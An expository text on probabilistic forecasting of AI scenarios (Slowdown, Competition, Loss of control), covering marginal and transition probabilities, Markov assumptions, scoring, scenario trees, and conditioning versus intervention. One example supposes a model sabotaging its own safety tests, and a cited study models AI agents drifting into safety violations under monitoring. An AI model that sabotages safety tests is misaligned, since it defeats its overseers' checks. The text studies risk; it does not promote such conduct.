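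The bounds are tight for very likely scenarios. If Slowdown has a 90% chance at each date, the chance of both is at least 80%, so a slowdown in 2028 has at least about an 89% chance of still being there in 2030. For unlikely scenarios, the bounds can be useless. If Slowdown has a 5% chance in 2028 and a 40% chance in 2030, the chance that a 2028 slowdown lasts could be anything from 0 to 100%, although the chance that Competition turns into Slowdown must be between 36.8% and 42.1%. Such a wide range is a problem because people often want a plan for unlikely scenarios. More dates make the problem worse. With three dates at 40% each, the chance of a slowdown on at least one of them could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

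In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for continuous quantities such as electricity demand or stock returns. They join the forecast distributions for two dates in two ways, first pairing high values with high values and then high values with low ones. The single-date distributions are the same both times, but the probabilities of events that depend on both dates differ. They also warn that people who assume independence usually underestimate persistence, because in most series high values tend to follow high values. A reader who multiplies 40% by 40% to get the chance of a lasting slowdown is assuming independence, perhaps without noticing.

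### Estimating transitions from totals

Political scientists face the same problem after every election. They know each party's total this time and last time, but the ballot is secret, so they don't know how many people switched. Statisticians call the attempt to infer conditional probabilities from marginal ones "ecological inference". Without further assumptions, the totals only narrow the answer to a range, given again by the Fréchet bounds, which Duncan and Davis applied to this problem in 1953. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) points out that these bounds are generally wide.

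Having more voters doesn't solve the problem. Pavía and Forcina (2026), in *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie–Read power divergence*, discuss an older method that takes all the tables of switches consistent with the totals and picks the one closest to uniform. As the number of voters grows, the estimate generally settles on the table this rule selects, which needn't be the true one. They instead assume that the same table applies at every polling station in a district. Stations where a party used to be strong and stations where it used to be weak then provide different equations for the same unknowns.

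That assumption can fail badly. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) tests several methods on data where the truth is known. In North Carolina's voter file, 19.5% of White voters and 73.8% of Black voters are registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. A widely used model by the political scientist Gary King estimated a gap of 72 points from precinct totals alone. In part of a Wisconsin congressional district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House. A straight line fitted to the precinct totals gave 9%, and also implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose that candidate. One reason for such errors is that Biden's voters were least likely to split their vote in precincts where almost everyone voted for Biden, and those precincts have the most influence on the fitted line, which nobody can check for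 from the totals alone.

AI forecasters have only one world to study, with no equivalent of separate polling stations, but they can use marginals for several dates. If the transition table is the same every year, each year's marginals provide new equations for the same unknowns. In the four-scenario example, these equations are enough to find the unknowns, because the year 1 marginals are the Competition row and the year 2 marginals then give the Slowdown row. For instance, the chance that a slowdown lasts another year is (0.195 − 0.70 × 0.15) / 0.15 = 0.60.

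But the calculation is sensitive to rounding. The marginal probability of Loss of control in year 2 is 17.3%, which most forecasters would round to 17%. The chance of moving from Slowdown to Loss of control then comes out as (0.17 − 0.10 − 0.70 × 0.10) / 0.15 = 0, instead of 2%. If the forecaster had written 18%, the result would be 6.7%. And if the table can change between the first year and the second, even the exact marginals are consistent with any value for this chance from 0 to 48.7%.

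*Time Varying Markov Process with Partially Observed Aggregate Data* (Gourieroux and Jasiak, 2020) shows how much researchers can learn from aggregate data when they observe only part of it, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. An unchanging table of transition probabilities for three states has six free numbers. If researchers can see only one state's share of the population, they can determine three combinations of those numbers while the shares are changing, but only one once the shares have settled. Restricting the table helps a lot. If people can only move forward, for example from healthy to infected to dead, the table has just three free numbers, and the data are generally enough to find them.

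The 60/40 forecast is the hard case because its marginals never change. Even then, researchers can estimate transitions if they can observe a large population. Bernstein and Sheldon (2016), in *Consistently Estimating Markov Chains with Noisy Aggregate Data*, do this using how counts at different dates vary together. Suppose 1,000 separate companies each have a 40% chance of being in some state. If no company ever switches, an unusually high count at one date will be repeated exactly at the next, whereas if the dates are independent, it has no effect on the next count. *A convex approach for Markov chain estimation from aggregate data* (2025) also reports recovering the true transitions in numerical experiments, provided the system moved around enough. Neither method helps with a forecast about the whole world, because the 40% is then one person's degree of belief and has no random fluctuations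 to learn from.

### Transitions need a starting point

Two analysts can accept every number in the four-scenario transition table and still disagree about the chance of Loss of control by the end of year 3. One thinks the world is in Competition, which gives her a 22.9% chance. The other thinks a slowdown has already begun, which gives him 8.6%. A colleague who gives each view even odds gets 15.7%. If the two analysts compared only their transition probabilities, they would miss this disagreement.

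How much the starting scenario matters depends on how persistent the scenarios are. With no switching, any initial split between Competition and Slowdown lasts forever, so the transition table places no limits on the marginals. With independence, the chance of Slowdown at the next date is 40% whatever the current scenario. If every slowdown ends by the next date, a world that starts in Competition has a 66.7% chance of Slowdown after one step and a 22.2% chance after two, with the swings shrinking until the probability settles at 40%. In the four-scenario example, the effect of the start never disappears, because the world can get stuck in an absorbing scenario.

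### Different decisions need different numbers

An insurer whose policy pays out if a slowdown is in force on 31 December 2030 needs only the marginal probability for that date. Perez-Diaz and colleagues distinguish forecasting tasks like this one from tasks that require whole paths. A factory that monitors a furnace's temperature needs only a likely range for each minute. An engineer who wants to know when a machine's vibration will first pass a safety limit needs whole paths, as does an official who wants to know how long pollution will stay above a legal threshold.

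Marginals are enough to calculate an expected total, because expected values add up across dates whatever the dependence between them. Suppose a chip supplier loses $10 million at each of the two dates if the world is then in Slowdown. Its expected loss is $8 million in all three models. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, treat the price of an asset as the discounted expectation of its future cash flows. Marginals are enough to calculate that price if each year's cash flow depends only on that year's scenario and the discount rates are fixed.

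Marginal probabilities alone are not enough to determine the risk around the expected loss. The supplier's chance of losing $20 million is 40% with no switching, 16% with independence and 0% if every slowdown ends. If a loss of $15 million would bankrupt the company, those are also its chances of bankruptcy.

The same is true of a project that pays only if a slowdown lasts. Suppose a company can spend $20 million today on equipment for checking compliance with an AI agreement, and will earn $100 million if the world is in Slowdown at both dates but nothing otherwise. The expected revenue is $40 million in the first model, $16 million in the second and zero in the third, so it exceeds the cost only in the first.

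Transition probabilities also show how a forecaster would respond to news. If the world is in Slowdown in 2028, the chance of Slowdown in 2030 becomes 100%, 40% or 0%, depending on the transition probabilities. A forecaster who published only marginals hasn't told her readers which way she would revise her forecast, or whether she would revise it at all.

### Planning on a scenario tree

Multistage stochastic programming is an established method in operations research for making decisions that unfold over time. The planner makes a decision, sees how some of the uncertainty turns out, decides again, and so on, usually aiming to minimize expected cost or maximize expected profit. To do this on a computer, planners normally represent the uncertainty as a scenario tree, which they can build with free software such as the package in *Scentree* (2026).

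A scenario tree contains both marginals and branch probabilities, and an example shows why planners want the branch probabilities. A regulator can set up an inspection team at a cost of 50. The team will be worth 100 if the world is in Slowdown in 2030 and nothing otherwise. The cost is the same whether the regulator commits today or waits to see which scenario the world is in by 2028.

| | No switching | Independence | Every slowdown ends |
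|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from committing today | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Best plan after waiting | Set up the team if 2028 is in Slowdown | Never set it up | Set up the team if 2028 is in Competition |
| Expected gain from the best plan | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Even though the payoff depends on a single date, the regulator can't work out what to do in 2028 from the marginals, because the best plan if no switching occurs is the opposite of the best plan if every slowdown ends.

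The plan also depends on when the regulator gets information. According to *Fused ultrametric Gromov-Wasserstein for Scenario Tree generation in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2026), a good tree should match the uncertain process and preserve when the uncertainty is revealed, but established methods for generating trees usually achieve one at the expense of the other. If the regulator couldn't tell until 2029 whether the 2028 slowdown was genuine, and by then it was too late to recruit inspectors, waiting would be worth nothing, even though the path probabilities would be the same as before.

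Yu and Shen (2024), in *On the Value of Risk-Averse Multistage Stochastic Programming in Capacity Planning*, compared plans that fix all capacity purchases at the start with plans that adjust as demand becomes known. Adjusting saved much more on trees where the possible next steps depend on the history than on trees where they are the same from every node. This fits the regulator example, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because the history-dependent trees also had more distinct levels of demand and different marginals. Adjusting could save money even if demand were independent across periods, since Yu and Shen's planners see each period's demand before they buy that period's capacity. In their case study of electric-car charging stations in the United States, adjusting saved about 5% when average demand and its spread stayed constant.

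The gain is much larger in a worked problem in *Scenario trees and policy selection for multistage stochastic programming using machine learning* (2011), where expected profit rises about 45%, from 260 to 375, when the planner can adapt at every stage. According to earlier work cited there, no known structural feature of a problem guarantees a large gain, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the particular numbers. The regulator example shows that transitions can matter, but finding out whether they do in a real decision would take a calculation for that decision.

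### Is it redundant to state both?

The strongest objection to stating both is that the starting point and every transition already determine the marginals. Anyone can calculate them with the forward rule, so stating them adds nothing. This is mathematically correct. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their forecasts: whole paths determine the distribution at every date without any extra assumption, whereas going from single dates to paths requires an assumption about dependence. On this view, the forecaster should publish the transitions and let readers calculate the marginals.

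Most readers won't calculate the marginal probabilities from the conditional ones. Getting from the four-scenario table to a 22.9% chance of Loss of control by year 3 takes repeated multiplication, and finding the eventual 47.8% chance takes a pair of simultaneous equations. A reader who sees 10% and 2% in the table may well conclude that the risk is modest.

Stating both marginal and conditional probabilities also helps forecasters check their own numbers. Suppose a forecaster fills in the four-scenario table and separately judges the chance of Loss of control by year 3 to be 10%. The table and the 10% are each fine alone, but they contradict each other, so she has to change at least one of them. She would not have found the contradiction if she had stated only one. The check works only if she judges the marginal separately, because a marginal calculated from the table will always agree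 with it.

A further problem with the objection is that it assumes a complete set of transitions, and completeness is expensive. With n scenarios, marginals take n − 1 free numbers per date, since the last one follows from the requirement that they sum to 1. A transition table takes n(n − 1) free numbers per step. For four scenarios that is 3 against 12. In the four-scenario example it is 3 against 6, because the rows for the two absorbing scenarios are already known. The totals grow at different rates:

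| What the forecaster states | Free numbers for 3 years | Free numbers for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals for every year | 9 | 30 |
| One transition table for all years | 6 | 6 |
| A separate transition table for each year | 15 | 57 |
| Every branch of the full tree | 21 | 3,069 |

(The first year needs only the Competition row, so separate tables take 15 numbers, not 18.) The single table takes few numbers because it rests on two strong assumptions, that the transition probabilities stay the same for a decade and that history doesn't matter. A forecaster who rejects those assumptions is unlikely to have opinions about 57 numbers, let alone 3,069.

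A forecaster may have only a partial model. She might have a view on how likely a slowdown is in 2028 and 2030, and on how long international agreements tend to last, but not on how races end. Suppose she gives Slowdown 40% at both dates and says that a slowdown in 2028 has a 70% chance of still being in force in 2030. None of these probabilities implies the others, but together they complete a forecast with two scenarios, Slowdown and Competition. The chance of Slowdown at both dates is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and the chance that Competition in 2028 becomes Slowdown in 2030 is (0.40 − 0.28) / 0.60 = 20%. With more scenarios, one or two transition probabilities wouldn't complete the forecast, but they would still narrow the range of probabilities the paths could have.

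The objection holds for a complete model with a stated starting point, especially if it comes with a spreadsheet or code. Printing the marginals is then a convenience for readers, and the agreement between the marginals and the table isn't evidence that either is correct.

A forecaster may also have reason to give only marginals. Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, generated whole paths, but its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 give only a range of values for each date. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts after the change. This is an improvement for someone whose every decision depends on the value at a single date.

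### Scoring the forecasts

Questions about a single date, the kind forecasters most often answer, can't distinguish the three 60/40 models. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. If the world is in Slowdown in 2028, all three models score ln 0.40 = −0.92 on the question for that year. They also tie on the 2030 question and on every other question about either date alone, as long as the forecasts were made before 2028.

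Their scores for the whole path are very different:

| 2028, then 2030 | No switching | Independence | Every slowdown ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, Slowdown | ln 0.40 = −0.92 | ln 0.16 = −1.83 | −∞ |
| Slowdown, Competition | −∞ | ln 0.24 = −1.43 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 |
| Competition, Slowdown | −∞ | ln 0.24 = −1.43 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 |
| Competition, Competition | ln 0.60 = −0.51 | ln 0.36 = −1.02 | ln 0.20 = −1.61 |

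The infinite penalties come from assigning zero probability to something that happened, which is a good reason not to take either extreme model literally.

Adding up the scores for the separate dates doesn't solve the problem. If the world is in Slowdown on both dates, every forecaster gets about −0.92 for each date, and the unrounded scores add up to about −1.83. This is the path score for independence, so the sum scores every forecaster as if they thought the two dates were unrelated.

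The log score of a path splits into a marginal part and a conditional part:

ln P(Slowdown in both) = ln P(Slowdown in 2028) + ln P(Slowdown in 2030 | Slowdown in 2028).

A tournament organiser who wants to test transitions can ask for the conditional probability in advance, or she can let people update their 2030 forecasts once they know what happened in 2028 and then score the updated forecasts.

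Statisticians have studied this problem for quantities such as wind speed and electricity prices. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that scoring rules for single quantities cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only in how the quantities depend on each other. Scoring rules for several quantities at once can, but some do it poorly. The best known, the energy score, reacts only weakly to errors about dependence. One remedy, in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), is to score the marginals and the dependence separately and then combine the two scores.

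The choice of score can change which model ranks first. In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own path-generating model with models that forecast each date separately. On single-date accuracy, TimesFM-3 came first with 0.490 and the larger version of PathFM came second with 0.474. On the quality of whole paths, PathFM led by 0.546 to 0.487. The path comparison is less clean because TimesFM-3 doesn't produce paths. Yao and colleagues had to construct them by assuming that values at different dates were either independent or rose and fell in perfect step, and they counted whichever did better. They also designed the path benchmark themselves. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if single-date scores miss much of what a path forecast contains.

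Conditional forecasts have their own scoring problem because they can be scored only if the condition occurs. If the world is in Competition in 2028, nobody will learn whether a slowdown that year would have lasted. In the four-scenario example, there is a 74.5% chance that the world is not in Slowdown at the end of either year 1 or year 2. If so, nothing in the first three years tests the Slowdown row of the table. A forecaster who cares about her score therefore has little reason to think hard about that row, even though anyone planning for a slowdown depends on it.

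Even when the condition does occur, one observed path is weak evidence. Slowdown at both dates is 0.40 / 0.16 = 2.5 times as likely under no switching as under independence. A forecaster who starts with even odds on the two models should end up about 71% confident in no switching. If she learned the result for only one date, she should stay at 50%.

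## When the current scenario is not enough to predict the next

The transition table in the four-scenario example has a single row for Slowdown. An agreement that developers signed last month and one that has held for five years therefore get the same 60% chance of being in force a year later. This is the Markov assumption, which in symbols is

P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i, and everything before t) = P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i).

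Under the Markov assumption, once the forecaster knows the present scenario, the past adds nothing to the prediction. Keown-Stoneman, Horrocks and colleagues (2015) give a medical example in *Multi-state models for investigating possible stages leading to bipolar disorder*. They followed children of parents with bipolar disorder and estimated the risk of developing it after age 18 for those who had already had major depression. Under the assumption, neither the time spent in a state nor the states before it affect the risk, so a depression that began at 12 counts the same as one that began at 17.

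If the forecaster assumes that the next scenario depends only on the current one, they can merge all nodes for the same scenario and year, start a new forecast from any date without considering how the world got there, and fill in a small table instead of thousands of branches. The assumption is worth making when it is roughly true.

### Duration and route

How long a scenario has lasted may affect what happens next. A new agreement could be weakest in its first months, before anyone has hired inspectors, or it could weaken with age as the participants learn to cheat. Maltzahn, Hoff and colleagues (2021), in *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities*, expect effects in both directions among Norwegian workers. People who have worked for a long time probably hold more stable jobs, which makes them more likely to stay in work, while the law limits how long anyone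 can stay on certain benefits.

How the world reached the current scenario may matter too. A slowdown that follows a frightening accident might last longer than one that follows a chip shortage, and a second slowdown might be less stable than the first. Vilsmeier and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence on history in 628 stem cell transplant patients. They added the number of earlier episodes of chronic graft-versus-host disease to a model of the patients' risks and clearly rejected the Markov assumption (p < 0.001).

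### Durable and fragile slowdowns

History can also matter when nothing about the scenario changes with age, because the forecaster is learning. Suppose slowdowns come in two types. A durable one has a 90% chance of surviving each year, and a fragile one has a 50% chance. Nobody can tell them apart at the start, and the forecaster considers them equally likely.

The chance that a new slowdown survives its first year is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 70%. If it does, the chance that it is durable rises, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to 0.45 / 0.70 = 64.3%. Its chance of surviving the second year is then 0.643 × 0.90 + 0.357 × 0.50 = 75.7%. The chance of surviving both years is therefore 0.70 × 0.757 = 53%, rather than 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%.

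| Year of the slowdown | Chance it is durable, if it has got this far | Chance it survives this year, if it has got this far | Chance it lasts to the end of this year | The same, with 70% every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 75.7% | 53% | 49% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 80.6% | 42.7% | 34.3% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 84.1% | 35.9% | 24% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 86.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

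A gap of 4 percentage points after two years is tolerable. After ten years, the correct chance is 17.5%, but a forecaster who uses 70% for every year gets 2.8%, which is too low by a factor of about six.

No slowdown in this example gets stronger; the survival rate rises because the fragile ones drop out. An observer who sees only the survival rate may be unable to tell this apart from a world where agreements strengthen with age. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) proves a general result like this for the risk of death early in life, which falls as children grow. If the risk falls smoothly enough (its rate of decline also slows, and so on through all the higher derivatives), differences between individuals whose own risks never change can always explain the fall.

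The average can even move in the opposite direction from one of its parts. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture of two groups, one with a constant risk and one whose risk rises with age. The overall risk falls at first because the constant-risk group starts with the higher risk and its share of the survivors shrinks. A declining rate of collapse among AI agreements would therefore be weak evidence that any particular agreement was becoming safer.

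### What averaged transitions still get right

When the next scenario depends on earlier scenarios as well as the current one, a forecaster can still average the transition probabilities for a given year, weighting each possible history by its probability given the current scenario. These averages produce correct marginals, but they can be wrong for a particular path.

Suppose, for example, that whether a slowdown is durable or fragile depends on a fact about the world, such as whether inspectors can detect secret training runs. A second slowdown is then the same type as the first. The world starts in Slowdown, and a collapse leads to Competition. Each year in Competition, there is a 20% chance that a new slowdown starts, regardless of the world's type.

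At the end of year 2, the chance of Slowdown is 59%. Slowdowns that never broke account for 53 points of this, and new ones that followed a collapse account for 6. The unbroken ones have an 80.6% chance of surviving year 3, but the new ones have only a 56.7% chance, because the earlier collapse is evidence that the world is the fragile type. The weighted average is 78.1%, and with it the forward rule gives the correct marginal for year 3, 0.59 × 0.781 + 0.41 × 0.20 = 54.3%.

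Overgaard (2019) builds his proof in *State occupation probabilities in non-Markov models* on this identity. A single step of the forward rule doesn't need the Markov assumption, so the forecaster can repeat it with each year's averages for any number of dates.

The same averages do worse on questions that begin from a known point:

| Quantity | Chaining the averages | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in year 3, seen from the start | 54.3% | 54.3% |
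| Slowdown in year 3, given Slowdown in year 1 | 64.0% | 65.9% |
| Slowdown in year 3, given Competition in year 1 | 31.6% | 27.3% |
| Slowdown in year 3, given Competition in year 1 and Slowdown in year 2 | 78.1% | 56.7% |
| The path Competition, Slowdown, Slowdown | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The second row is too low and the third is too high, and the two errors cancel exactly in the first row. The fourth row would hurt a policymaker who has watched one slowdown collapse and another begin, because the table gives the new one nearly an 80% chance of lasting the year.

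Even the marginals require the averages to be right for each year. A forecaster who estimates that a new slowdown has a 70% chance of surviving a year, and uses that figure for every year, will get 47.5% for year 3 instead of 54.3%. People probably think of a new slowdown when they estimate how often slowdowns survive, so this mistake seems more likely in practice than the subtler ones in the table.

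### Two targets in medical statistics

Medical statisticians have faced the same problem with patients. They treat "state occupation probabilities" (marginals) and transition probabilities as separate quantities, and the standard tool for estimating both is the Aalen-Johansen estimator. Each time someone changes state, it calculates the share of people in the old state who made that move. It then multiplies the resulting tables of shares in time order, like the forward rule with very short steps.

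For a long time, statisticians thought the estimator needed the Markov assumption. In 2001, Datta and Satten argued that it doesn't need the assumption to estimate occupation probabilities, provided that patients drop out of the study for reasons unrelated to their illness. Overgaard doubted that every step of their argument held without the assumption, but reached the same conclusion another way. In the transplant data, where the assumption clearly failed, Vilsmeier and colleagues found that the estimator gave similar curves for survival free of relapse and chronic disease whether they used a simple model or one that included earlier episodes.

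Transition probabilities from a later date have no such guarantee. The usual remedy is landmarking. *Estimating state occupation and transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models* (2020) traces it to a 2014 proposal for a simple model of illness and death, which was later extended to models in general. To estimate what happens to people who are on sick leave on day 100, the analyst applies the Aalen-Johansen estimator to those people only. Within that group, the transition probability is an occupation probability, so the guarantee applies again.

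Maltzahn and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They used Norwegian registers to follow all 184,951 men born from 1971 to 1976, each for 14.5 years from July of the year he turned 21. At any time, a man was in work, unemployed, on sick leave, in education or permanently disabled. One analysis covered the 23,288 men who had finished a general high school course and scored well on the army's cognitive test. Only 72 of them were on sick leave on day 100.

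For those 72, the standard method gave far higher chances of later being in work or education than landmarking did, probably because it uses data from everyone who was ever on sick leave, including many with milder problems. In a second analysis, of 463 men who were unemployed on day 3,000, the two methods differed less.

Landmarking throws away most of the data. Maltzahn and colleagues measured the effect in simulations, where they knew the truth. When people differed only a little in how fast they returned to work, landmarking did worse than the standard method because the extra noise outweighed the bias it removed. They propose a compromise that uses the small group only for transitions where a statistical test finds that history matters, and everybody's data for the rest. The compromise did best when one transition depended on history, but it did slightly worse than pure landmarking for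 some forecasts when all transitions did.

Newer work still treats the two targets separately. *Random Jump Forests* (2026), for example, estimates occupation probabilities from what is known about a person at the start, and leaves transitions from a later date to landmarking. Landmarking is impossible for AI futures because there is no group of worlds to select from. A forecaster who wants the probability of each scenario given a particular history has to think about that history directly.

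### Calendar time and an uncertain present

Transition probabilities can change from year to year without violating the Markov assumption. In *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data*, Bluhmki, Putter and colleagues (2019) define it as the assumption that the next move can depend on the present state and the date, but not on the rest of the history. *Markov Models for Health Economic Evaluations* (2017) calls a model "non-homogeneous" if its transitions depend on the date and "semi-Markov" if they depend on the time spent in the current state.

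In AI, the date surely matters, because developers are racing to build systems that get more capable every year. Suppose the yearly chance of going from Competition to Loss of control is 5%, then 10%, then 15%, instead of 10% each year, and the chance of staying in Competition changes to compensate. The chance of Loss of control by the end of year 3 falls slightly, from 22.9% to 21.5%. With the same three figures in reverse order, it would be 24.6%, because the highest risk would come early, when the world is most likely to be in Competition. The constant table is only slightly off over three years, but after that it puts the yearly risk for a world in Competition at 10% when the true figure is 15% and perhaps still rising.

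Because we observe only one world, it is hard to separate the effect of the calendar date from the effect of how long a scenario has lasted. A slowdown that began in 2027 is two years old in 2029. If it seems less likely to end by then, its age and the date explain this equally well.

Uncertainty about the present scenario is a separate problem. The analyst in the earlier example gave an announced slowdown only a 20% chance of being real, which put the chance of Loss of control within a year, given the announcement, at 8.4%. The 2% in the Slowdown row is the risk given a real slowdown. The answer to a forecasting question that begins "If developers announce a slowdown" is conditional on the announcement, so it does not belong in the transition table.

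This uncertainty also makes history matter again. Suppose inspectors carry out several surprise checks this week. Developers who are really holding back always pass, and developers who are secretly racing pass half the time. After one pass, the chance of a real slowdown rises from 20% to 33%. After three, it is 67%, and the chance of Loss of control has fallen from 8.4% to 4.7%. The announcement is the same throughout, and the underlying table still satisfies the Markov assumption, which fails only for what the analyst can see.

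### Putting the history into the scenario

The standard fix is to expand the state to include the part of the history that matters. When that is how long the state has lasted, health economists use "tunnel states", which a patient can occupy for only one period before leaving or moving on to the next. *A Tutorial on Time-Dependent Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (2021) gives the number of states as the original number, plus the number of tunnel states, minus one for the state they replace. Splitting Slowdown into its first year, second year and all later years turns four scenarios into 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The last of these Slowdown states has to be an exception to the one-period limit, which works if the transition probabilities have roughly levelled off by then.

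To account for the route, the forecaster could separate the first slowdown from later ones. She must also split Competition into worlds that have never had a slowdown and worlds where one has collapsed. Otherwise, the model will no longer record the collapse once the race resumes.

| Model of the next ten years | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Four scenarios, one table | 6 |
| Slowdown split by age, one table | 12 |
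| First and later slowdowns separated, one table | 12 |
| Both splits, one table | 24 |
| Four scenarios, a new table each year | 57 |
| Slowdown split by age, a new table each year | 102 |
| Full tree | 3,069 |

Only the full tree needs no assumption about which parts of the history matter. An enlarged state can still leave out part of the history that matters. One model that Vilsmeier and colleagues used has separate states for the first and second episodes of the disease and for the healthy periods around them, and their test rejected the Markov assumption for that model too.

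Statisticians with data can use a simple formula that lets the risk vary with the time of entry into the current state, as *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026) describes, or with the number of earlier visits. This adds only a few numbers to estimate, instead of a new set of probabilities for every age, but the formula has to have roughly the right shape.

A forecaster who has a theory of why history matters may do better still. In the durable/fragile example, three numbers (90%, 50% and the even odds) are enough to calculate a survival chance for every future year. If the state records the type, the model satisfies the Markov assumption again. Nobody can observe the type, though, so the forecaster has to keep updating the odds. That seems worth the effort, and other people can also argue with the theory, which is hard to do with a table of 102 numbers.

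### A Markov chain from expert scores

The demographic study by Schweizer and colleagues applies the Markov assumption to the kind of scenarios planners write, in this case 27 combinations of low, medium or high population, income and education. It uses a method called cross-impact balances. Experts score how the factors affect one another, usually from −3 to 3, and the analyst adds up the scores that apply in a given scenario. In a world with low population, high income and low education, the rescaled scores add up to −20 for low education, 7 for medium and 13 for high. Because low education doesn't have the highest score, the scenario is inconsistent, and education should rise.

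The traditional method repeats such corrections until it reaches a scenario that needs none. If all the factors change at once, 15 of the 27 starting scenarios lead to low population, high income and high education. Eight lead to a loop between two scenarios. Only one ends in the "demographic trap" of high population, low income and low education, and it starts there. If the factors change one at a time in a fixed order, six scenarios end in the trap and the loop disappears.

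Schweizer and colleagues replaced these fixed corrections with probabilities, using four different rules. All four made the rich, educated scenario the most likely in the long run, but its probability depended on the rule. The entropy of a forecast is 0 bits if a single scenario is certain and 4.75 bits if all 27 are equally probable. The four rules gave 0.098, 0.56, 0.79 and 3.57 bits, so one put almost all the probability on a single scenario while another spread it across many. Schweizer and colleagues accept a conclusion such as "this scenario appears stable" but advise against quoting a probability like 0.473.

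That advice is right for other reasons too. The steps have no fixed length, so a 5% chance per step can't be converted into a chance per year. The scores also depend only on the present scenario, which builds in the Markov assumption without testing it. A review of demography that Schweizer and colleagues cite suggests that the assumption may not hold, because rates of change matter as well as levels, and a rate of change involves at least one earlier date. Schweizer and colleagues also warn about factors that can't be reversed, such as a technological breakthrough. A chain that can move in any direction may go from a scenario with a breakthrough back to one without it, which would be a serious defect in a model of AI.

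### Markov chains for AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports that AI risk modelers have become good at developing scenarios but have few methods for assigning them probabilities. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Elija Perrier proposes borrowing Markov chains from reliability engineering.

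Perrier tries this on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. In the Markov version, the chance that the total cost or delay exceeds 100 units rises from 4% without AI to 6% with AI in part of the business and 11% with AI throughout. Perrier also runs a version with copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. There, the chance of exceeding 30 units falls from 17% to 11% to 5% across the same three cases, although the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is higher with AI throughout than without it. The thresholds differ and all the inputs are hypothetical, so the results are evidence only about the models. Still, it is uncomfortable that AI makes a bad day more likely in one reasonable model of the business and less likely in another.

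Perrier suggests research on chains whose transitions change over time. Such chains would help with AI systems that improve or develop new faults, but not with a flaw that was there all along. If the same AI model runs all three stages, a failure in forecasting is a reason to worry about picking too, even after the forecasting system is working again. But once a chain with states for normal operation, minor failure and major failure returns to normal, its predictions no longer depend on the earlier failure, just as the four-scenario model's predictions don't depend on whether a slowdown has already collapsed.

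*SafetyDrift* (2026) fits a chain to step-by-step records of AI agents carrying out tasks, with a safety violation as the absorbing state. The chain gave an agent in a "mild" risk state a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but an agent in a "critical" state only 29.5%. This was partly because agents in the mild state were more likely to jump straight to a violation, and partly because mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states came from all kinds of tasks. Within each kind of task, the more serious states carried the higher risk. A monitor that relied on the pooled probabilities would watch the wrong agents, and adding the kind of task to the state would fix this.

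## The chance given a scenario and the effect of bringing it about

In the four-scenario example, the chance of Loss of control within a year is 10% from Competition and 2% from Slowdown. The 2% is the risk for worlds that are in Slowdown, however they got there, and those worlds may differ from the others in ways that affect the risk. A government that forced developers to slow down therefore might not cut the yearly risk from 10% to 2%.

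### A reversal

The difference can be large enough to reverse a policy conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alarming evidence about AI appears next year, such as a model sabotaging its own safety tests. If it appears, developers have a 60% chance of agreeing to slow down. If it doesn't, they have a 10% chance. The evidence is alarming for good reason, because AI is much more dangerous in the worlds where it appears:

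| Path | Probability of the path | Chance of loss of control on this path |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence, slowdown | 0.30 | 20% |
| Alarming evidence, no slowdown | 0.20 | 40% |
| No such evidence, slowdown | 0.05 | 2% |
| No such evidence, no slowdown | 0.45 | 5% |

A slowdown happens in 35% of worlds. The risk given a slowdown is (0.30 × 20% + 0.05 × 2%) / 0.35 = 17.4%. The risk given no slowdown is (0.20 × 40% + 0.45 × 5%) / 0.65 = 15.8%. Worlds with a slowdown are slightly more dangerous than worlds without one, even though a slowdown cuts the risk by at least half whether or not alarming evidence appears. This is because alarming evidence is present in 86% of worlds with a slowdown but only 31% of the others.

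If someone imposes a slowdown regardless of the evidence, this doesn't change how dangerous AI is. The alarming evidence still has a 50% chance of appearing, so the risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. If someone prevents a slowdown in every case, the risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. Imposing a slowdown therefore roughly halves the risk, but a reader who compared 17.4% with 15.8% would think that slowdowns do slight harm.

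On a scenario tree, these are two different operations. To condition on a slowdown, the forecaster deletes every path without one and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. To impose a slowdown, she sets the probability of each slowdown branch to 1 and leaves all the other branch probabilities alone. In symbols, with L for loss of control, S for a slowdown and a for whether the evidence appears,

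P(L | S) = Σₐ P(L | S, a) × P(a | S)

P(L | do(S)) = Σₐ P(L | S, a) × P(a).

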